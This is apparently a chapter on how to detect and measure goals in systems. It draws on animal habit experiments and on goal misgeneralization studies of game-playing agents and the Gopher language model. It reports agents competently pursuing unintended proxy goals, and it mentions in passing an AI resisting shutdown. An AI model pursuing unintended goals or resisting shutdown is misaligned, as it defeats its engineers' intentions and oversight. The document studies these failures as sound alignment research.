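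His definition of a goal as a set of states to reach is also restrictive, as he acknowledged. The body keeps the water content of blood nearly constant all day, but the formula would give it a perfect score for reaching the right amount once. The formula also doesn't deal naturally with a goal of avoiding something, such as finishing a game level without touching an enemy, unless each state's description includes a record of what has happened so far.

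### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised the more basic objection that Shimi had no good reason for choosing these formulas over others. Shimi had called his scores "sufficient statistics" for goal-directedness, a statistical term for summaries that retain everything in the data that bears on a question. To justify the term, Wentworth said, Shimi would have to argue that nothing else about the system's behaviour could matter, and he had argued only that his scores seemed relevant.

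Wentworth's main example was the explainability factor. Its error at each step is the gap between the value the trained policy assigns to its highest-valued action and the value it assigns to the action the system took, divided by the first value. Suppose the values are 10 for jumping and 8 for running, and the system runs. The error is (10 − 8)/10, or 0.2. Adding 90 to both values leaves jumping better by the same amount, but the error becomes (100 − 98)/100, or 0.02. The same goal can therefore count as a good or bad explanation of the same behaviour, depending on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

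The generalization factor has a similar weakness. Lee and McShea also corrected for chance when they measured persistence, but they then divided by one minus the correction, so that a perfect performer always scored 1. There is no obvious reason to prefer Shimi's method to theirs, and the choice can change which goal scores higher. For example, the game agent achieves the goal of getting a quarter of the way along the level in all four levels. If random action gets there quickly enough for a correction of 0.5, Shimi's formula gives this goal 0.5, less than the coin's 0.65. Lee and McShea's rescaling gives it (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and gives the coin (0.75 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.72.

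Wentworth argued that when several conflicting formulas all seem like plausible measures of an intuitive concept, we do not yet understand the concept well enough to measure it, and the formulas are only proxies. He compared Shimi's scores to judging an AI's actions by how often a person presses an approval button, and predicted that the scores would fail in the same way if anyone optimized a system to score well on them.

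Shimi first replied that he had no proof that his scores were sufficient, but that making the claim gave later work something definite to test. After a private conversation, he agreed with Wentworth. He now said that the arguments for a definition are like a set of equations, and if the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to present one as *the* solution. Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) uses his own proposal as an example of rushing to an ad hoc formula and then studying the formula instead of the idea behind it.

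The objection affects some results more than others. In the four levels above, the coin and the wall have the same correction and the wall has the higher success rate, so any formula that rewards success and treats the two goals alike will rank the wall first. The choice of formula matters when we compare goals of different difficulty, or when we want a number that means something on its own, such as a cutoff for having a goal. An observer who cannot justify a single formula could still rely on the results that all the plausible formulas share.

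A more ambitious response is to look for reasons to single out one formula. Researchers can start from an established mathematical framework, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues did in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) with methods based on entropy. *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* instead recommends starting with one purpose for which people need the concept, working out what that purpose requires, and only later trying to unify the results for several purposes. Shimi credits this approach to Wentworth. A comment on the essay suggests using at least three purposes that are as different as possible. One could be predicting whether a machine would resist being switched off, which would probably favour measuring what the machine attempts over counting its successes.

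## Goals and habits in animal experiments

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press in order to get the food, or only because it is back in the box where pressing has produced food before. Psychologists call the pressing *goal-directed* in the first case and a *habit*, meaning a response that the surroundings trigger automatically, in the second. Both explanations predict the same presses as long as nothing changes, so psychologists change something after the rat has learned to press, to tell them apart.

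### Dickinson's two criteria

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that an action counts as goal-directed only if it depends on both what its outcome is worth to the animal now and whether the action still causes that outcome. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that a drop in the value of food should directly reduce a rat's lever pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and can use its current needs to judge whether the food is worth having.

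A *contingency test* checks whether an animal keeps acting when the action no longer causes the outcome. The experimenter delivers food at the same rate whether or not the rat presses the lever, or makes each press cancel food that would have come anyway. The rat still wants the food but no longer has a reason to press. One drawback is that the rat can discover the change only by experiencing it, so the experimenter has to separate what the rat already knew from what it learns during the test.

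*Outcome devaluation*, which tests whether an animal's behavior depends on the present value of its outcome, largely avoids this problem. In the version Adams and Dickinson developed in the early 1980s, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter lets it eat pellets and makes it ill with lithium chloride, so that it comes to dislike them. Control rats receive the same pellets and the same drug at separate times, so they become just as ill but don't come to dislike the pellets. Finally, all the rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

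The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because if presses still produced the unpleasant pellets, any rat could gradually learn to stop. Without them, a rat has reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

In experiments Adams published in 1982, some rats earned 100 pellets before the devaluation and others earned 500. After 100 pellets, the rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the controls. After 500, they pressed it about as much as the controls. Longer practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

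One explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the box and the response until the link controls the behaviour. Another, which Dickinson suggested later, is that a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it hardly ever experiences a period with neither pressing nor food, and so it loses track of how the food depends on pressing. De Wit and colleagues report that rats that have a choice between two responses during training remain goal-directed even after extensive training, which Dickinson's suggestion would help explain.

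Long training does not always produce habits in rats, as Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In another experiment, rats were trained for a long time to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. They kept pressing the lever after eating their fill of the food it produced, but pulled the chain less after eating their fill of the other food. Psychologists therefore classify a particular action in a particular setting as goal-directed, and one animal can have goal-directed actions and habits at the same time.

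### Attempts to create habits in people

By 2018 only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press buttons for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group was more inclined to keep pressing for that snack.

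De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce such an effect, and the last two attempts closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
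| Press a key to earn pictured coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a button for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Press a button for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock task, the experimenters devalued one outcome by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. People then cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 per cent on average, and to the other signal by only 2 per cent. The amount of training made no reliable difference in any of the five experiments. The noise task came closest to showing one (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were no less sensitive than those with the least. In each of the last three experiments, a statistical comparison favoured no effect of training on sensitivity by a factor of about four, which is moderate evidence.

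The experiments don't show that people lack habits. The training may have been too short, since in a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average. People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them when they pay attention. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which might have made overriding habits harder. An observer who sees only the responses cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether a person who keeps pressing has a strong habit or weak control over it.

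Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved training to a phone game and found that longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation, although more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding within a session of about an hour. But its first experiment excluded around half of the participants, and nobody has yet checked whether the task agrees with other measures of habit.

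### Three kinds of shift

Devaluation differs from the changes of situation in earlier examples, such as moving a dog's bowl or the coin in the game. We can distinguish three kinds of shift by what they change.

An observer can change the *route* to an outcome, for example by putting a tree between a falcon and a mouse. The outcome is still worth having, but the old movements no longer lead to it. The observer then looks for plasticity. Contingency tests also change the route, since they make the old action useless but leave the food as desirable as ever.

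An observer can also separate the outcome from its usual *cues*, for example by placing the coin away from the wall or by shining artificial light on plankton that normally get their light from the sun. A system that pursues the outcome should then follow the outcome rather than the cue.

Finally, an observer can change how much the animal values the outcome. The first two kinds of shift test whether the animal keeps pursuing the outcome, but after devaluation a goal-directed animal should stop pursuing it.

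This is awkward for the generalization criterion. If the candidate goal is "get pellets", the rat that presses whether the pellets are good or bad seems to pursue it more consistently than the rat that stops when they are bad, yet psychologists say that only the second rat's pressing is goal-directed. We could reword the goal as "get food that is good to eat now", just as we described the minimax player as trying to win under the current rules. But an observer who may add a condition whenever an animal stops can protect any hypothesis. With rats, we can check the added condition independently by offering them the pellets directly and seeing whether they eat them.

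An experiment can also combine the kinds of shift. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more stale popcorn there, but their habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. Staleness lowered the popcorn's value, and the change of room removed the usual cues. The contrast suggests that being in the cinema triggered the eating.

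The coin is harder to devalue for the trained game agent. Engineers could make it worth minus 10 points, but once training has stopped, points no longer affect what the agent does. If the agent kept running to the coin, this would not show a habit, because it would not have learned that the coin was now bad. A fair test would need an agent that could learn the coin's new value without practising the run, as the rat learns about the pellets away from the lever.

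### The wasp that repeats its routine

Changing the situation partway through a task can reveal that an animal is following a fixed rule. The best-known example concerns *Sphex*, a digger wasp that paralyses crickets to feed its young. The wasp drags a cricket to the edge of her burrow, leaves it there, goes inside, comes out and pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She brought it back to the edge and went inside again without it. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp and always got the same result.

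Without Fabre's interference, the visit looks like a sensible check that all is well. The repetitions suggest a simpler rule, that putting a cricket down at the entrance triggers a visit even if the wasp has just made one.

The story became a standard illustration of mindless behaviour, for which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish". *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how writers kept repeating the story and leaving out contrary evidence, beginning with Fabre's own. In another colony of the same species, Fabre found that wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeatedly tested a wasp of a different species, and she broke the routine each time. In the first test she pulled her prey straight in after they had moved it five times, and the next day after four. In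 the last test she put it back at the entrance and went inside seven times before she pulled it in.

Later studies also gave mixed results. One species of *Ammophila*, a related group of wasps that hunt caterpillars, could repeat the routine up to twenty times before abandoning it, but another repeated it only three or four times. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of each of 31 wasps to as many as 15 places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten pulled the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So many wasps do repeat the routine rigidly, but digger wasps in general cannot be assumed to do so.

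The visit may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repeatedly repositioning the prey and going back in probably helped keep the prey from getting stuck. An experimenter who assumes the second visit is pointless may therefore mistake a reasonable precaution for a failure.

Even taken at face value, Fabre's forty trials do not show that the wasp had no goal. She persisted in bringing the cricket to the burrow, retrieving it every time, and never got it inside because Fabre kept moving it. When Brockmann finally left the prey in its normal place, the wasps always drew it in. Fabre exposed a fixed step within a behaviour that otherwise compensated for his interference.

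Other parts of the wasps' behaviour are more flexible. The ethologist Gerard Baerends gave *Ammophila* wasps plaster nests so that he could change how many caterpillars were inside. The wasps inspected the nests and adjusted how much food they brought later. A single poorly chosen test could easily have missed this flexibility.

### The spider that takes detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prey on other spiders and often approach them by roundabout routes. An earlier explanation of jumping spiders' detours was that a spider with no straight path to its prey simply heads for objects that tend to bring it closer. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether *Portia fimbriata* could do more.

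Each spider started on top of a platform, where it could see two raised paths made of bent rods. One path led to a lure made from a dead spider. To reach either path, the spider had to climb down and walk to the pole where the path began, losing sight of the lure on the way. In some layouts it had to walk away from the lure at first, or go past the start of the wrong path. The spiders had grown up in the laboratory, and each took only one test, so they could not have learned the route by trial and error.

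Most of the spiders that chose a path chose the one that led to the lure, and this preference was statistically significant in five of the six layouts. Spiders that chose the wrong path were more likely to turn back. Nearly half of those on the wrong path gave up at the top of the first pole, even though spiders could not see the lure from there on either path. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how these spiders knew they had chosen the wrong path.

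*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter version, in which the experimenters removed the lures once the spider had left its tower. Of the spiders that chose a path, 251 chose correctly and 15 did not. The spiders could not have been steering by continuous signals from the lures, so they must have retained something from their first look.

Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* plans its route using an internal representation. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* cites successful detours by 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders as evidence that they can hold a plan of action in memory. The choices alone don't establish that the spiders plan a route. A spider might follow the rod by eye from the prey back to its pole, then walk to the place where its gaze ended. It would need to remember only that place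 and would not have to compare possible routes.

Tarsitano and Jackson looked for simple rules by comparing clockwise with anticlockwise routes, and routes that began towards the prey with routes that began away from it. They found no pattern that explained when spiders attempted a detour, but suggested that how the spiders scan their surroundings might explain it. The spiders could therefore still be following a rule about where to look.

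*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* recommends choosing the default hypothesis based on what biologists already know about an animal, so assuming that a small animal must be simple would not settle the matter either. *Portia* has a relatively large brain for an arachnid and hunts varied prey, which gives some reason to expect complex cognition.

For a behavioural account, the success of the detours matters more than which of these explanations is right. Even if a spider only follows rods with its eyes, that rule leads it towards prey in layouts it has never encountered. The rule that sent Fabre's wasp back into her burrow could do much less.

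## Goal misgeneralization experiments

Experimenters who train an agent control what it experiences before the test, which Fabre could not do with the wasps whose crickets he moved. They can hold one feature constant throughout training, such as the coin's position, and then change only that feature. Langosco and colleagues did this in 2021 and at first called the result an "objective robustness failure". In the version published in 2022, they adopted Rohin Shah's term *goal misgeneralization* for when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues an outcome other than the intended one.

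### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To decide whether the agent is still acting capably, they compare how well its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a set of fixed responses.

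Shah and colleagues wanted a definition for any learning system, including systems trained without rewards. They added a notion of capability to their existing notion of behaviour that is consistent with a goal. A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there much faster than they could train a new model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training on a little extra data. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a new setting if the model is capable of achieving the intended goal there, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

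The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose the coin is on a ledge that the game agent could reach only with a kind of jump it never had to learn, and the agent runs past it to the far end. Under Langosco's definition this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent's reward is low and it still seems to be pursuing something. If learning the jump would take a lot of training, it is not goal misgeneralization under Shah's definition, because the agent lacks an ability that the intended goal requires. Shah's classification seems right, since nobody could expect the agent to fetch that coin, but it depends on how much tuning still counts as quick. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

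Both definitions assume that the reward was correct. If engineers had rewarded the agent for touching the wall, it would score well by running to the wall, and the mistake would be in the reward. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores badly on the same reward it was trained on.

Langosco and colleagues thought this could happen only under two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels, and there must be a *proxy goal*, an unintended outcome that coincides with the intended one during training but not later. They expected agents to adopt a proxy goal mainly when it was easier to learn than the intended goal, or when agents achieved it more often and so received more frequent signs of progress.

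### The four tasks

Langosco and colleagues tested this on four tasks, all of them simple video games that the agent played from the pixels on the screen.

| Task | What earned reward | Constant in training | Changed at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The coin was at the far right, beside a wall | The coin was at a random reachable place | Generally ran past the coin to the far end |
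| First maze | Reaching a piece of cheese | The cheese was in the upper right corner | The cheese was at a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Second maze | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The target was both yellow and a line | The maze held a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102) |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | There were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

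The pattern recurred when they repeated training from different random starting points. They claimed only that a plausible proxy goal existed for each task and acknowledged that other goals might explain the same behaviour.

### How often the agent got the coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, because the coin usually lies on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on ordinary levels, as Langosco and colleagues had, and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent.

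Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. That is plausible, but a weak attraction to the coin would also produce a small difference.

Langosco and colleagues used a baseline that separates these explanations better. They calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the far end touched it more often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin influenced them somewhat.

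Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents and got a different result. When they made the coin invisible during testing, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost exactly the same reward as before, so it had apparently been hitting the coin by accident. Their agents used a different training algorithm and a network with memory of earlier screens, which Langosco's lacked. The coin had little effect on where the agents went in both experiments, but it may influence some trained agents slightly and others not at all.

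### What more varied training changed

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin during testing, and higher percentages made this even less likely.

Other kinds of variety in the training levels did not have this effect. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a set of nearly 100 million, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, but their agent still ran past the coin if the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. When they placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, the agent later collected coins anywhere in the level.

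This success does not quite establish that the agent pursued the coin from the start of each level. An agent that runs right until a coin is close and then takes it would also do well, because it starts at the left and has to pass the coin. The data support the claim that the agent takes coins it comes across, but they do not show whether it would turn back for a coin or go left to find one.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent without giving it any reward in the changed levels. Their system explored 50 such levels, moving mainly right, and recorded images. An algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward. One corresponded to reaching the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at example images and picked the coin. After 100,000 further steps of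 training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. Another version, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses without a person choosing, got it in 65.42 per cent.

These figures are hard to assess because the algorithm is proprietary to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and because the corrected agent, unlike the standard agent, had also practised in levels with moved coins. A better sign that the corrected agent's goal had changed is that it went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

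### Moving right or reaching the wall

In ordinary levels the wall is as far right as the agent can go, so an agent that wants to reach the wall behaves like one that wants to go as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back.

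The training method produces an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher by the wall at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. But the critic does not choose actions after training, so on a behavioural account the agent's goal was to move right.

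Later summaries often omit this detail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent as having learned to "go to the end of the level". That description fits the permeable-wall result only if "the end" means the farthest place the agent can reach, rather than the wall that was always next to the coin.

"Moving right" is also ambiguous. It could mean pursuing the outcome of being as far right as possible, or a tendency to press the right button and jump over obstacles. The agent would pass through the wall in either case. A level where the agent had to go left for some distance to reach the far right would help distinguish the two, much as the detours did for *Portia*.

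### Cheese, corners and mixtures

In the first maze task, Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner during training. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese elsewhere, but it still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large, possibly because going to the corner and then looking for cheese works well when the cheese is always nearby. A similar strategy in CoinRun takes the agent past coins anywhere in the level, but in a maze the route to the corner may not pass near the cheese.

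Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, which measured up to 25 by 25, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 that had a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese separated from the path to the top-right corner and the agent had to choose between them.

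The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. This is stronger evidence of pursuit than a similar figure would be in CoinRun, because the mazes have no loops, so an agent that simply followed the path to the corner would miss the cheese. "It pursues the corner" therefore describes this agent poorly. That description better fits the agents with the narrowest training, which had seen cheese only in the corner square or within the two-by-two region there. Those agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region.

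Mini and colleagues then asked whether features of the maze could predict when the agent would take the cheese. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of features, with three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

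The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. The regression correctly predicted the result in 82.4 per cent of mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the regression made a little over a third fewer errors.

Co-authors Peli and Alex examined these results further in a blog post. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without moving the cheese, the agent became less likely to head for it. They were less sure that the straight-line distance from the decision square mattered, because leaving it out did not change accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. They also warned that the distances are correlated with one another and that their statistical method was not rigorous.

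The straight-line distances bear on what kind of mixture this might be. An agent that gave the cheese and the corner fixed values, and preferred to get things sooner, would care how many steps away they were but not about the straight-line distance through walls. Peli and Alex think the agent is easier to describe as a set of simple tendencies whose strength depends on the surroundings. They concede that a neat utility function might still fit. For example, the agent might value cheese and also value being near the corner at every step, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game.

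Even "it pursues the cheese and the corner" may be too simple. An earlier write-up of the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, corrects that description, because in some mazes the agent went to neither. A mixture with enough adjustable weights could fit any behaviour, so it matters that the regression also predicted runs that were not used to choose its weights. It was still wrong in more than one maze in six, so there is plenty of room for a better description.

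### Colour and shape

The second maze task is different because the yellow line appeared at random places in training, so position played no part. At test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. Langosco and colleagues excluded mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent clearly preferred the gem, but this is goal misgeneralization only if the engineers wanted it to pursue lines, because the reward had never distinguished yellow things from lines.

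One comparison between a gem and a line also cannot show that agents generally follow colour. Brown and Young (2026) made many more comparisons in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents were trained on one target, and the other 96 on two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and some objects had a colour or one of two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

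To find out whether an agent's choices formed a consistent ranking, they gave each object a score. In their model, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))),

where a and b are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives about 0.73. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. Nothing in training required this, since no agent had earned a reward for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

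In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found in their second maze. The two studies used different objects, mazes and training, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they count against any simple rule about which feature an agent will follow. The particular shape or colour also mattered, with crosses having the strongest influence and black the weakest.

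Training history also affected the agents' preferences. Agents that learned a second target still tended to favour features of their first. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second target's new feature gained much less influence than it would have if the targets had shared nothing. Reversing the order of the targets could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. A ranking over colours and shapes describes these agents' behaviour better than "it pursues red crosses" does, although that phrase accurately describes the training task.

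### Keys and shields

In the keys and chests environment, keys are useful only for opening chests. Half the keys in the test levels were useless, yet the agent went out of its way to collect them all. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is a mixture of two goals.

The game displays the keys that the agent has already collected in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent also occasionally spent the rest of a level trying to reach them. This would gain nothing for an agent that wanted to hold many keys, so the behaviour suggests that this agent was drawn to anything that looked like a key.

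*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeats this task to test a training method that concentrates on levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The paper acknowledges that a proxy goal is hard to define here and instead reports the average number of keys the agent carried. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many. The paper concludes from this measure that agents with low scores could still gather keys competently. The measure is better evidence that the agents collected too many keys than of exactly what goal they were pursuing.

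Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points. If a monster caught an agent with a shield, both the shield and the monster disappeared. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

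Some agents trained in games of 25 steps and were then tested in games of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so these agents had little experience without them. In the longer games, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and those trained in short games then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained for 200. The agents caused the distribution shift themselves by destroying the monsters, without any change to the rules or the starting position.

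The agents trained on short games still collected apples, and Shah and colleagues place their goal between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present. They summarize the misgeneralized goal as "collect apples and shields", which is accurate but does not specify how many apples a shield is worth. An observer who worked that out from the test games would need different games to confirm it.

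### A language model that asked unnecessary questions

In another case, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, with ten worked examples. In each one, a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3, asking a person for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. Every example had two unknowns. They then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

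The model generally produced the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it produced an unnecessary question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it produced a question about the value of 6 and gave the answer, 8, only after the person had replied, despite the prompt's instruction to give the result once all the values were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the person at least one question before answering.

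The tests with other numbers of unknowns rule out the simpler explanation that the model merely copied the pattern of the examples, since it would then have asked two questions every time. However, each example began with a question, so the model may have learned to open with one and then continue until it had every value it needed. This habit would produce the same dialogues as a goal of asking at least once. Dickinson's approach would be to change what a question achieves, for instance by telling the model that each one costs the person money, and see whether the model stopped asking needless questions.

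Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples do not show how common it is. They found one example in an existing system, where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that already knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. These results support a fairly specific description, that the agent follows its partner, because the new partner never took the rewarded route.

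## Telling a different goal from a lost ability

A system can score low in a new situation because it is pursuing a different outcome, because it is pursuing the same outcome but can't reach it, or because it isn't pursuing anything, and we can't tell which from the score alone. In the coin game, for example, an agent that missed the coin might have run on to the far end, headed for the coin and fallen into lava, or stood in front of the first obstacle pressing buttons to no effect. Only the first would be goal misgeneralization, which requires competent pursuit of an unintended outcome. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it missed the coin and reached the end.

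### The problem of failure

Definitions based on plasticity have trouble with a system that has a goal but never reaches it, because they require the system to achieve the outcome. By this standard, a machine that always overshoots its target is no different from one that has no target. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such definitions "trial and success" theories and complained that they ignore behaviour directed at goals that nobody ever reaches. Tugby calls this the problem of failure.

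Scheffler saw that dropping the requirement of success would create another problem. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching is consistent with wanting a mouse, but also with wanting a bird. The natural reply is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, which the generalization criterion already allows.

We can also misjudge a system's goal by looking at what it would do. Tugby describes a cat that is waiting for a mouse, even though its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared and the cat would forget the mouse. Nissen's example is a person who wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried.

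We could add that the outcome must occur unless there is an obstacle, but then we need to define an obstacle. Tugby points out that nobody could list them all, and that defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome makes the condition trivial, because everything reaches every outcome unless something prevents it. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains what a system would do, and that we cannot define it in those terms. Even if he is right, an observer still needs a way to detect this property.

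A more modest remedy is to tolerate exceptions. Defining fragility raises the same difficulty, since a fragile glass wrapped in padding will not break when struck. Manley and Wasserman proposed that an object has a disposition such as fragility if it responds in a suitable proportion of cases. A definition of goals can likewise require a success rate below 100 per cent across a family of shifts. The salmon then counts as one failure among many trials, although someone still has to decide what proportion is suitable.

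Allowing exceptions will not help if the failure is systematic. Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that wants to kill its prey but nearly always misses slightly and only wounds it. Bedau makes a similar objection in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Malfunctioning systems would count as having the wrong goal because they persistently reach the wrong state. For example, a thermostat with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 25 degrees when its dial is set to 20.

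These objections assume that we already know the real goal. If the bird wants to kill, its behaviour should show this in some situation, such as when a wounded pigeon lies helpless in front of it. If it flies off contentedly even then, the claim that it wanted to kill starts to look unsupported. The thermostat is a harder case, because we know what its makers intended and a behavioural account leaves that out. Leaving out the makers' intentions seems to be an advantage for a trained model, since the question is whether the model acquired the goal its engineers intended.

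### How much competence a goal requires

A weak chess player who loses every game against a master is still trying to win. She captures a queen left undefended and avoids the checkmates she notices. She differs from the master in how well she understands the position. If she knew only the legal moves and chose among them at random, her play would not reveal a goal. So a system needs some competence for an observer to recognize its goal, but it does not need to succeed often.

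This suggests we can distinguish inability from a different goal by making the task easier. A weak player will start winning if her opponent plays without a queen, but a father who is letting his daughter win will find a way to lose even then. Similarly, if we suspect the game agent wants the coin but cannot make the jump to reach it, we can put the coin on flat ground.

Another approach adjusts the standard to the system's abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with the best it could do by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its capabilities allow, 0 means it did only as well as chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance, as the father might. A weak player who wins only a fifth of her games can score 1 if nobody with her abilities could win more.

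The observer has to measure those abilities separately. If the observer inferred them from the same games, it could explain every loss as a lack of ability, and even the father would score 1. A score above 1 shows that the observer underestimated what the agent could do.

### Agents and devices

Making the task easier works only if we already have a goal in mind. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on Dennett's intentional stance to offer a way to test whether any goal on a list explains a system's behaviour better than mechanical rules do. They call a system a *device* when it is described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* when it is described by what it optimizes.

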